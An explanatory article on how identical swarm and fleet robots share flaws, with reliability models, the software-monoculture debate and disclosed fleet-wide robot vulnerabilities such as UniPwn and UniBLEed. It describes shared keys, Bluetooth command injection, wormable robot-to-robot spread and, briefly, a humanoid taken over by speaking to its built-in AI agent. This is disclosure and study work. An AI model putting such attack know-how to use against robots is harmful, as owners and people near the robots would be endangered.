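# Identical robots in a swarm: can one exploit compromise every member?

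## Why are swarm robots built alike, and what could go wrong?

A robot swarm is a group of many fairly simple robots that coordinate without a central controller. Each robot responds to its own sensor readings and to signals from nearby robots, and the group's behaviour emerges from these local interactions. Engineers have proposed using swarms to contain oil spills, clear mines and search collapsed buildings. They usually make the robots identical, so that any robot can do the work of any other and the loss of one does not end the mission. Security researchers worry that this uniformity also helps an attacker, who may need to find only one flaw to get into every robot.

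Suppose a mapping company sends 100 identical drones to survey a flooded valley. No operator or lead drone directs them. Each drone photographs the ground below it, keeps its distance from its neighbours, exchanges lists of finished patches with any drone in radio range, and flies to the nearest patch missing from its list. If one drone hits a power line, its neighbours photograph the patches it would have covered. The survey takes a little longer, and the company loses one cheap drone.

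This example fits the usual academic definition. Şahin's *Swarm Robotics* (2005) requires a large number of autonomous robots, in a few homogeneous groups, that are each fairly incapable alone and can sense and communicate only locally. Most researchers would consider 10 to 20 robots enough. Official usage is looser. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, applies the word to any three or more coordinated drones, including those controlled by a ground station and those flying preplanned paths in light displays.

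A fleet, unlike a swarm, is a group of robots of one make or one owner that share software or services but need not cooperate. If the mapping company rented its 100 drones to 100 farmers, the drones would become a fleet. They would still run the same program and take updates from the same server, but no drone would depend on another. A flaw in the shared program would be present in all 100 drones, whether they were a swarm or a fleet.

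Homogeneity means sameness among the members, but robots can be alike in one respect and differ in another, so a report of homogeneity needs to specify what is the same. The survey drones have the same hardware, software, behaviour rules, learned model for recognising flooded houses in photographs, and credentials (the secret keys a drone uses to prove that it belongs to the group). The manufacturer could give every drone its own key and leave everything else identical.

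### The case for identical members

Swarm robots are built alike mainly so that they can replace one another. Şahin put redundancy first among the sources of a swarm's robustness. When one robot fails, another makes up for it, so each individual is dispensable. That works only if the substitute can do the lost robot's job. If only three of the 100 drones carried thermal cameras, losing those three would end the thermal survey. Vojnar, Bierska and Buhnova (2024), in *Scenarios for Trust Management in Swarm Robotics*, also expect a swarm's members to be identical, or else compatible, so that the whole group never depends on one robot. Compatible robots have to do the same work and follow the same protocol, but they can run different code.

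Cost is another reason to build swarm robots alike. Şahin considered mass production essential to deploying swarms, since only cheap robots are dispensable. A single design also means a single program, and Şahin's criteria allow a global channel for loading it onto the whole swarm, provided that the robots do not use that channel to coordinate. A swarm with no central controller in flight can therefore still get all its software from one source.

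Uniform behaviour rules also make coordination simpler. A drone that follows a fixed rule for keeping its distance can rely on its neighbours to follow the same rule. In *Software and Behavior Diversification for Swarm Robotics Systems*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2023) attribute the synchronised behaviour of swarms partly to shared protocols and control algorithms. They trace this design choice to models of animal behaviour. Ants, termites, bees and wasps gave the field its first examples of large groups that do complicated work with nobody in charge.

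In *Security in Swarm Robotics*, Laing, Ng and colleagues (2016) observe that robots in a homogeneous group often need no individual identity, because a robot usually has to know only whether another belongs to its swarm. This helps when memory and battery power are limited, but it also encourages designers to use one secret shared by the whole swarm.

### Why removing the commander leaves the common flaw

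A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops the whole system. A ground station that directed all 100 drones would be one. Swarm design removes it by spreading control over the members, but Vojnar and colleagues point out that a shared store of information becomes a single point of failure when a malicious robot can alter the records and the others keep using them.

A common-mode vulnerability is a weakness that many members share, so that one cause can defeat them all. The idea comes from reliability engineering. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers two or more components that fail in the same manner because of a single event or cause. In the survey swarm, a bug in the software that reads incoming radio messages would be a vulnerability of this kind. The survey can continue without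 any one drone, but all 100 drones and every spare in the van contain the bug.

The early literature treated the lack of a central commander as if it also ruled out shared defects. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, wrote that swarms have no hierarchical command structure and "hence no common mode failure point or vulnerability". This does not follow, because every member of a swarm without a commander can still carry the same defect. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini repeated the claim in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, and in the next sentence described a swarm as a number of identical units. Laing and colleagues, citing the claim in their security survey, gave the phrase as "no common node failure point or vulnerability". With "node" in place of "mode", the claim about failure points is much easier to defend, since a swarm has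 no central node to lose.

Security specialists saw part of the problem early. In *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics*, Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin (2008) offered what they believed was the first catalogue of the field's security challenges. They too described swarms as lacking points of control, but counted this as a challenge because nobody could restrain a swarm that misbehaved. They also warned that an attacker who captured one robot and extracted its credentials could harm the others. This is a common-mode vulnerability, although the paper doesn't call it one, and it lies in the robots' keys instead of their code. Eight years later, Laing and colleagues found that much swarm research still assumed there were no adversaries.

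An identical backup can fail from the same fault as the original, as happened on the first Ariane 5 flight in June 1996. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it had two units for measuring its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software converted a number without guarding against out-of-range values, and the new rocket's trajectory produced one. The specification required a unit to shut down on any such error, so both shut down almost simultaneously, although neither had a hardware fault. The board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures", which an identical backup does protect against.

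The arithmetic of redundancy has the same gap in it. Winfield and Nembrini began with the simplest reliability model, in which N robots fail independently, each with probability p, and the swarm fails only if all of them do:

R = 1 − p^N

Here R is the probability that the swarm keeps working. With p = 0.1, three robots give 0.999, and 100 robots make total failure a matter of one chance in 10^100. They rejected this model because most swarms stop functioning long before the last robot dies. For identical robots there is another objection, which is that multiplying the probabilities requires the failures to be independent. Add a probability c that some single event defeats every member at once, and the formula becomes

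R = (1 − c)(1 − p^N)

which can never rise above 1 − c. If c is one in a hundred, the swarm's reliability stops at 0.99, and the company gains nothing on that score by buying 10,000 drones instead of 100. Even this flatters the swarm when the single event is an attack, since an attacker can pick the moment and try again.

### What reliability research found about numbers

Even independent faults can cause a swarm serious trouble. Winfield and Nembrini studied a swarm of identical wireless robots that travel to a beacon and surround it, staying together by turning back whenever they lose touch with too many neighbours. They used failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers list the faults that a component can have and work out what each would do to the system. They considered how six faults in a robot (motors, communications, avoidance sensors, beacon sensor, control system, everything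 at once) would affect each of five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

All six serious cases involved the same mechanism. A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works remains part of the network, so its neighbours keep trying to stay close to it, and this holds the swarm back. A robot that loses all power does far less damage, because the others treat it as an obstacle and go round it. Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms can be called robust, but their analysis assumed faults in only a small number of robots, conservatively under 5 per cent of the swarm, or at most four of the 100 survey drones. A flaw that disabled all 100 would be well outside the cases they examined.

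Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the anchoring effect on physical robots. They used ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots made for teaching, which moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. This method of travel needs at least five working robots. They disabled one or two robots, either completely or only in the motors, and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them, running each case ten times.

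| Fault | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s; only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

The times varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for one robot with dead motors was 417 seconds), but the difference between a completely failed robot and a partly failed one is clear. With two partly failed robots out of ten, the swarm broke down completely in four runs. In the other six, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

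In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, bigger swarms cope worse with failed robots. In this kind of swarm, speed falls with the square root of the number of robots while diameter grows with it, so the time needed to leave a failed robot behind rises in direct proportion to the size of the group, by about 88 seconds per robot. A bigger swarm also has more breakdowns per hour. Assuming that a swarm can tolerate 10 per cent of its members failing, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, they calculated a reliability of only 0.5 for 40 robots. On the same figures, a swarm of 100 would need almost two and a half hours to get clear, and about 26 robots would fail in that time, though the swarm can tolerate only ten failures. If robots ran for 24 hours on average between failures, a swarm could grow to 70 members before its reliability dropped to 0.9, compared with 20 members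 at eight hours.

These figures are extrapolated from ten robots and one algorithm, and they depend on the group having to travel together. Survey drones that spread out over a valley would not anchor one another, but partial failure could still harm the survey. If a drone with a broken camera keeps listing patches as finished, it leaves holes in the map that no neighbour will fill, whereas the others can pick up the work of a drone that has crashed. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that nobody can take a swarm's robustness for granted and that large swarms will need an active way to deal with failed or rogue members, and that conclusion does seem to generalise.

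Neither study involved an attacker. Bjerknes and Winfield induced faults to imitate breakdowns. Winfield and Nembrini analyzed only random errors and set aside design mistakes, which they called systematic errors and which include most software vulnerabilities. Still, their results suggest why an attack could be worse than an accident. Someone who controls a robot can deliberately leave it half-working, the condition that did the most harm in the experiments, and two such robots in ten were sometimes enough to stop the group. Someone with an exploit, a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants, might be able to compromise more than two. Li and colleagues argue that because swarm robots are so uniform, an attacker can obtain a copy of their common software, search it for a vulnerability, turn it into an exploit, and then target every robot that runs the same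 version.

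## When does one exploit work on every identical robot?

An attacker who wants to compromise all 100 survey drones has to obtain a copy of the drone or its software, find a flaw in it, build an exploit, reach the other drones, and succeed before the mapping company responds. If any of these steps fails, the attack won't compromise the whole swarm, however alike the drones are. Uniformity helps mainly with the first three steps, which the attacker completes once for all 100 drones, while the last two have to succeed for each drone.

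### From one robot to all of them

An attacker may be able to get a copy of the robot simply by buying one. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes splitting the price of a Unitree robot dog with another researcher and spending seven days hacking it. A company that builds its own drones and never sells them is a harder target, although an attacker could recover and study any drone that comes down in the flooded valley. Li and colleagues also allow for an attacker who learns of a flaw from a public disclosure and so doesn't need a robot to find it.

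Finding a flaw used to require rare skills, which gave robot makers some protection. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that an AI tool called CAI found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots. Its developers estimate that this would once have taken months of specialist research. A drone with little code and few ways of receiving input still has less for such a tool to find, but no company can assume that the program it shipped has no flaws.

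An exploit that works on the attacker's own drone must also transfer, meaning that it works on another robot without a redesign. Small differences can prevent this. The target may run an older release, or the factory may have changed its supplier of radio chips halfway through the order. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a 2008 report on a workshop for the US Air Force, Fred Schneider notes that many attacks depend on low-level details of a program. If those details differ, the attack tends to crash the program instead of taking control of it. A crash is better than a takeover on a desktop computer, but the benefit is smaller for a drone in flight, which may fall.

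Suppose an attacker needs seven days to produce a working exploit and one minute to use it on each drone. Compromising 100 identical drones would then take seven days and 100 minutes. If every drone ran its own unrelated program, the attacker would need about 700 days.

Whether the attacker can reach the other drones depends on where the flaw is. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the radio software from a distance, but a flaw in the charging port requires physical access to each drone. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) draws a similar distinction for a group of backup servers. Guessing the passwords of N servers takes N times the effort if each has its own well-chosen password, but using a back door that exists in every server takes almost no extra effort. If the flaw is wormable, meaning that a compromised drone can compromise others without human help,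 the attacker needs to reach only one drone.

The company may still ground the drones, revoke a key or install a patch in time. However, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, finds that current security designs treat each robot in isolation and include no coordinated way to quarantine part of a fleet. A patient attacker can also gain access quietly, before the company knows to respond, and then use it on every drone at once.

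### What carries over from the monoculture debate

People made this argument about computers long before they made it about swarms. In an early 2002 letter to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, quoted in ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004), two biologists wrote that reliance on one operating system had made communication easier but had also amplified virulent programs. They called this an electronic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. In September 2003, the security specialist Dan Geer and colleagues published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, a 25-page report that blamed the Internet's frailty on Microsoft's dominance and complex code. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

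Geer explained the reasoning later that year in an exchange with Dave Aucsmith in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). He separates attacks on unique and essential systems, such as the GPS satellites, from cascades, in which each compromised computer starts attacking others. Spending on layered defences and backups can protect a unique system. A cascade depends on easy propagation, which Geer says "peaks when all platforms are exactly alike", because the attacking program has no decisions to make and only has to find the next machine.

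The basic premise that identical copies contain identical flaws carries over to robots, and probably holds better for them than it did for computers. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Bruce Schneier (2010) concluded that a 2003 report he had co-written exaggerated how alike computers were. The Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Two computers with the same operating system could still have different firewalls, patches, settings and antivirus programs. Survey drones don't differ much in these ways, because the same technician loads the same files onto all of them in one afternoon and they fly on the same radio network. If 100 farmers rented the drones, their networks and update habits would soon diverge, and Schneier's objection would apply more.

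A study can also assume that one exploit works on every identical device. Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, simulated attacks that spread from one networked device to the next. In their model, an attacker who knows a flaw in a software package always compromises a neighbouring device that runs it. For an unfamiliar package, the chance of compromise depends on how severe its known vulnerabilities are. The first rule is a reasonable worst case, but because it assumes perfect transfer, the simulation can't show how often real exploits transfer.

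Geer also assumed that a victim can attack its neighbours. Swarm robots have to accept messages from one another to cooperate, so an attacker who controls one has at least a channel to the rest. Robots in a fleet may have no such channel, but they often share a server that gives an attacker an equally good route to them.

The premise about popularity applies less well to a swarm. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, described a "monoculture penalty": common products attract more attackers, and infections spread faster among them because a random attempt is more likely to hit a vulnerable machine. Few attackers would study a one-off swarm of 100 drones unless they wanted to attack that one. But if an attacker does compromise one drone, all its neighbours are running the same vulnerable program. A swarm built on a widely used autopilot is also exposed to the attackers that the autopilot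 attracts elsewhere.

Geer proposed running different platforms. Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost, which is also true for robots. In 2006, Microsoft announced a limited form of diversity for Windows Vista, which would scramble the arrangement of its code. This is artificial diversity, in which a tool automatically produces differences between copies of one program. The copies still come from one supplier and contain the same mistakes, but an exploit that relies on a particular arrangement may fail on them.

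### The layers at which robots can be the same

Reliability engineers attribute a shared failure to a root cause and a coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define the coupling factor as a property that makes several items susceptible to the same cause. Their examples include the same hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. In the survey swarm, a bug would be the root cause and the shared program the coupling factor. The company can fix the bug, if it knows about it, or reduce what the drones have in common. To do the latter, it has to know which layer an attacker would use.

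| Shared layer | Attack on all the robots | What would stop the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Interfere with a sensor or chip that has the same weakness in every robot | Different components |
| Firmware (the robot's built-in software) | Take control through a bug | Variants that lack the bug or resist the exploit |
| Credentials | Pose as a member or operator with a stolen key | A separate key for each robot |
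| Cloud service | Send commands or read data through the common server | Separate permissions for each robot, enforced by the server |
| Behaviour rules | Stage a situation to which every robot responds badly | Different or randomised rules |
| Learned model | Present an input that every copy misreads | Separately trained models |

Changing robots at one layer may not protect them at another. According to Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), attackers will probably target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots, and recent cases fit this. James (2026) reported in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* that one stolen certificate gave access to other Shark robot vacuums in the same cloud region. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports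 that a single researcher could access conversations from what appeared to be every active robot of one make. Scrambling each robot's firmware would probably not have helped in either case.

The layers also depend on one another. *SoK* (2025), a security assessment of humanoid robots, divides a robot into seven layers and estimates, for three commercial models, how an attack on one layer enables an attack on the next. The survey company might give every drone its own key and still lose all 100 keys, because a firmware bug that gives an attacker control of each drone may also give access to its key.

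An attacker can exploit the behaviour rules without controlling any member of the swarm. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who sends their own robot into the swarm's path to trigger a mistake in the swarm's logic. Differently compiled programs that follow the same rules would all make that mistake. Even giving the robots different rules might not fully remove the shared risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers groups of AI agents in which every agent runs a different model and suffers independent shocks. It proves that a common risk remains if the agents respond to one another and the strength of their response varies with the environment. The theorem is about AI agents, but swarm robots also coordinate by responding to one another.

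*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests a way to test whether learned models share weaknesses. In its example, testers show five fraud-detection agents the same new kinds of fraud and measure how similar their answers are. If all five confidently pass a fraudulent transaction, they share a blind spot. The mapping company could run this test with altered photographs of flooded houses if it had several models to compare. But its drones run 100 copies of one model, so it already knows that the same photograph will produce the same answer. Only differences in angle and light might keep some of the drones from being fooled.

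### How sameness changes the odds

A software variant is one of several versions that do the same job but differ in layout, code or origin. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining a working exploit for any given variant, and that the exploit then succeeds on every drone running that variant. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, because the owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take.

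The expected loss is ten drones however the company arranges the variants. Each drone has a 10 per cent chance of falling, and the average number lost is the sum of those chances, whether or not the drones fall together. With k equal groups and independent flaws, the standard deviation, which measures how far the outcome typically lies from the average, is

100 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / k) = 30/√k

| Variants in a swarm of 100 | Standard deviation | At least one drone lost | More than 10 lost | Half or more lost | All lost |
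|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 15 | 34% | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 65% | 26% | 0.2% | 1 in 10^10 |
| 100 | 3 | 99.997% | 42% | about 6 in 10^24 | 1 in 10^100 |

The number of variants changes the spread of losses but not the average. With one variant, the company usually loses nothing but occasionally loses the whole swarm. With 100, it is almost certain to lose some drones, but the chance of losing more than 20 is below one in a thousand. The four-variant figures treat each group of 25 as a single unit. The chance that all four groups escape is 0.9^4, or 66 per cent, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of losing at least one. The company loses half the swarm if two groups are compromised and the whole swarm if all four are, which has a probability of 0.1^4.

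How many program variants the company should use depends on how many drones it can lose. Variety makes ordinary losses more frequent, so it protects a swarm only if the swarm can absorb them. A survey that can finish with 51 drones gains a great deal from even four variants. A swarm that fails once it loses more than a tenth of its members, the tolerance that Bjerknes and Winfield assumed in their reliability estimates, does best with a single variant. That swarm fails 10 per cent of the time with one program and 42 per cent of the time with 100, because the average loss is already at that limit.

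Diversity does the most harm where one compromised robot is enough. If every drone carries the key to the swarm's encrypted channel, an attacker who wants to listen in needs to compromise only one drone, of any variant. The chance that the attacker can do so rises from 10 per cent with one variant to 34 per cent with four and to near certainty with 100. Schneider describes the same problem in office networks, where computers inside a protected group trust one another. Mixing different computers gives the attacker more weaknesses to choose from, and exploiting any one of them gives access to the rest of the group. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a redundant set of servers becomes a series system, in which one failure is enough to bring down the whole, if corrupted data on one server can subvert the others.

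These figures assume that every variant is equally hard to break however many there are. In practice, using more variants could lower or raise the average loss. An attacker with time to study only one program could take at most 25 drones from a four-variant swarm, so the average loss would fall. But a company that spreads one security budget over four programs may end up with four weaker ones. If the chance of an exploit doubled to 20 per cent for each, the average loss would double, and the chance of losing half the swarm or more would be 18 per cent, higher than with the single well-made program. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on computer networks and found that diversity did not always improve security, largely because its effect depended on the quality of the different implementations.

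The supply of suitable operating systems also limits diversity. Bradner (2004) estimated that if an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, a single flaw would endanger about a tenth of its machines. Bradner still considered the monoculture argument "accurate but irrelevant", because finding more than three suitable systems would be next to impossible.

### When flaws are partly shared

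The figures for several variants also assume that their flaws are independent, which is rarely true. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula from research on software reliability to calculate how often two different defences, A and B, fail against the same attack:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that defences A and B fail. The functions θ_A and θ_B give the chance of failure against each particular attack, and their covariance measures how much the two defences tend to fail against the same attacks. The covariance is zero if the failures are independent, and it can be negative if A is strong where B is weak.

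The formula also applies to two drone variants that face the same attacker. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, with a 19 per cent chance of breaking any variant, and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent. If the breaks were independent, the chance of losing both variants would be 1 per cent. It is actually 1.8 per cent, even if the programs have nothing in common, because an attacker who breaks one variant is probably skilled and so more likely to break the other. With four variants, the chance of losing all of them is 0.065 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent under independence.

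Programs written separately can also contain the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments, separately written versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though a combination of versions was still much more reliable on average than a single version. Using AI to write the variants may not remove the problem. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined code that groups of AI agents wrote and reviewed, and found many security blind spots that different models shared. Some types of vulnerability became more common over successive rounds of review.

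Reliability engineers often handle partly shared failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of a single component into an independent part and a part due to causes that defeat all the components together:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The factor β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. Components fail independently at β = 0 and always fail together at β = 1. In this model, β and the failure rate of a single robot determine c, the probability in the previous section's formula that one event defeats every robot.

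Replacing the failure rate with each drone's 10 per cent chance of falling to an attack gives a rough estimate for the survey swarm. If β is 0.05, the chance of losing all 100 drones to a shared flaw is 0.05 × 0.1, or half a per cent. Otherwise the company loses nine or ten drones on average. Even a β of 0.001 gives a 0.01 per cent chance of losing every drone, the same as with four fully independent variants. Once a swarm has more than a few variants, nearly all the risk of total loss comes from whatever the variants still share.

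β is difficult to estimate. Rausand and Lundteigen list expert judgement, checklists and failure records as the usual methods. A 1987 checklist produces values from 0.001 for the best-separated designs to 0.3 for the worst, and the checklist in IEC 61508, the international safety standard, gives 0.005 to 0.05 for control logic and 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors. These values describe accidental failures in industrial equipment and are a poor guide to attacks. β may be close to 1 for a radio exploit against 100 copies of the same firmware, but it is close to 0 for the theft of a key that only one drone uses, so a single β for the whole robot would hide the difference between the layers.

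The model also treats every shared cause as defeating every component, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider too cautious in many cases. Vesely's 1977 binomial failure rate model allows for partial losses. Shocks arrive at random, and each component fails in a given shock with probability p, independently of the others. With three components and p = 0.2, all three fail in 0.8 per cent of shocks, and at least two fail in 10.4 per cent.

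For the survey swarm, the shock would be an attacker using a finished exploit, and p would be the chance that a given drone is in range and unpatched. If p is 0.6, the attacker compromises about 60 of the 100 drones on average, and there is only about a 2 per cent chance of compromising fewer than 50. This model comes closer to Schneier's account of the Storm worm, which infected at most about 1 per cent of the computers it might have reached. But the drones are unlikely to be compromised independently, since those that share a radio network tend to be in range together. Neither model covers an exploit that spreads from drone to drone, because engineers class such cascading failures separately from common-cause failures.

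## Has one flaw exposed whole fleets of real robots?

Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers and hobbyists published at least six flaws that each exposed a large part of a manufacturer's robots. The flaws affected commercial fleets of robot dogs, humanoids, vacuum cleaners or lawnmowers, none of which worked together as a swarm. The people who found the flaws tested far fewer robots than they believed to be vulnerable, partly because they could not lawfully take over strangers' machines.

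| Case | What the robots shared | Robots tested | Robots apparently exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (September 2025) | Firmware and a secret key | Unitree Go2 and G1, number not stated | All Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robots |
| Skynet Starter Kit (December 2025) | Cloud service | At least one humanoid | All Unitree G1 robots on the internet |
| DJI Romo vacuum (February 2026) | Message server | The finder's own and a journalist's | About 7,000 |
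| Hookii lawnmower (spring 2026) | Login details and message server | One | 267 |
| Shark vacuums (July 2026) | Message server | Two | About 674,000 |
| UniBLEed (August 2026) | Firmware and cloud service | Two | All Unitree G1 robots with firmware up to 1.5.2 |

### One key for dogs and humanoids

Unitree Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, sells robot dogs and humanoids at prices many laboratories can afford. Each robot has a Bluetooth service that lets its owner connect it to Wi-Fi from a phone. Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*, showed that anyone within Bluetooth range could use this service to take complete control of the robot. They called the exploit UniPwn and published it on 20 September 2025.

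UniPwn relied on three mistakes. Every robot protected its set-up messages with the same built-in key. Each robot treated anyone who had that key as an authorised user. It also passed the network details it received to its operating system without checking whether they contained commands. An attacker who extracted the key from one robot could therefore use it on any other. Makris had posted the key on X by July 2025, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports, so attackers no longer needed to extract it themselves.

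The exploit worked on both four-legged robots (the Go2 and B2) and two-legged ones (the G1 and H1). According to NVD (2025), the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, all Unitree models use firmware derived from a single codebase, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. Both branches contained the flaw. A buyer who mixed four-legged robots with humanoids for variety would have had the same vulnerability in both, and the mapping company could make a similar mistake by buying large and small drones from one manufacturer.

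*CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a formal disclosure by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), describes the flaw as present in every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware, but lists tested versions only for the Go2 and G1. The claim about the H1 and B2 may rest on shared code, though Makris and Finisterre wrote their published tool to support all four models.

Makris and Finisterre also call the flaw "completely wormable". A Unitree robot has the Bluetooth radio needed to attack its neighbours, so malware on one robot could search for others in range and take them over. They report no test of this. The tool they published can restart a robot, switch on remote login or run commands of the user's choice, but they do not list self-spreading among its functions. Still, the untested step is a small one, because the exploit already worked over Bluetooth from an ordinary computer, and a compromised robot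 is a computer with the same kind of radio.

The number of robots such malware would encounter is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* pointed out that its spread in practice would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. AHA! noted that a robot can walk. An attacker who took over one could therefore steer it towards others instead of waiting for them to come into range.

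Unitree responded slowly. Makris found the flaw on 14 April 2025, a colleague had a working exploit 11 days later, and the researchers first contacted the company on 14 May. According to Makris and Finisterre, Unitree set up an email address for security reports but refused both an in-person demonstration and the loan of a robot. On 20 July it told them that fixes would take "quarters or years", and after 25 July it stopped replying. IEEE Spectrum reports that nine days after the exploit became public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

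It is unclear whether or when Unitree fixed the flaw on every model. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the G1 as vulnerable up to firmware version 1.4.4 and the Go2 up to 1.1.8. Those are the newest versions that AHA! tested, so the list doesn't show that later ones are safe. Even a patch might not reach every robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that malware could stop a robot from accepting new firmware without its owner noticing.

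The same product line has since had another flaw of this type. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), a threat database entry from October, describes a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the Go2 and rates its severity 9.4 out of 10. The flaw affects firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, all newer than the versions INCIBE lists as vulnerable to UniPwn. An owner who kept every robot up to date could therefore have replaced one common-mode vulnerability with another.

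### Separate keys that the cloud gave away

By 2026 each Unitree G1 had its own key, but Olivier Laflamme found a way around it. He worked on the G1 for about three months and published his attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains why the separate keys gave so little protection. A G1 would send an encrypted copy of its key to any Bluetooth device nearby. This seemed safe, because only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the copy. But the service would do so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's network settings. A bug in the way the robot's Bluetooth program handled memory then let him run his own commands with full control. (He also found a separate way in through the robot's chatbot, but that one requires a network connection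 to the robot.)

Address randomisation also protected the G1. This simple form of artificial diversity places a program at an unpredictable location in memory. Laflamme got past it by using a second flaw to make the robot reveal the program's location. He had to do this extra work only once, because an attacker can presumably use the same method to get the layout of each new robot.

Laflamme considers UniBLEed wormable too, and unlike the UniPwn researchers he tested this. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) summarises his claim as an infection that passes from each G1 to the next in range "and so on indefinitely". He had two robots in one room, which is enough to show one infecting the other, but not the second infecting a third. Nothing obvious prevents that next infection if all three run the same firmware. The test also could not measure how well the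 attack would spread in a warehouse with dozens of robots that move about, run out of battery or have different updates installed.

At least one other demonstration has shown one robot infecting another. At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai in 2025, a compromised robot used short-range wireless signals to infect a second one that was not connected to any network, according to OODA Loop. Fanatical Futurist (2025) adds that the attackers took over the first robot, a Unitree humanoid, by speaking to its built-in AI agent, and that the second was compromised in less than three minutes. It identifies the wireless link as NFC, the technology in contactless bank cards, which normally works over a few centimetres. If that is right, the robots would have had to be almost touching. These are second-hand accounts of a stage demonstration, so they are weaker evidence than Laflamme's documented test,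 but they suggest that keeping a robot offline will not protect it from other robots.

Unitree handled Laflamme's report much better than the one a year earlier, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. Paganini writes that Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem, and paid him $5,000. The check stopped people from obtaining the keys of robots they did not own. However, the bugs in the robot itself were still there on 27 August, and owners could still recover their own robot's key, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

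That may leave a gap for anyone who owns many robots. If a university registered 20 G1s under one account, someone who stole that account's password could probably still have obtained all 20 keys. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable. On 1 September, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) notes, however, that Laflamme has not checked the fix himself.

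### Fleets behind one server

In the other cases, no robot had to attack another. Many consumer robots stay permanently connected to their manufacturer's message server, which relays commands from the owner's phone and sends back data from the robot. The server can reach every connected robot at any distance, so an attacker whom it wrongly authenticates as the owner can do the same.

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes how the AI tool CAI examined three consumer robots, including a Hookii Neomow lawnmower. Every mower of this type contained the same login details for the manufacturer's message server, which still had its default administrator password. Starting from one mower, CAI listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could command any of them. Human operators stepped in whenever the tests reached a manufacturer's servers, and IOActive does not report moving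 anyone else's mower, so 267 is best read as the number of robots CAI could have commanded.

Giving every mower its own login would probably not have been enough, because the administrator account controlled all of them. IOActive, which contributed to the study, says the testers contacted all three manufacturers. It quotes one reply, from the maker of a powered exoskeleton, which declined to accept vulnerability reports. IOActive mentions no fix for the mower.

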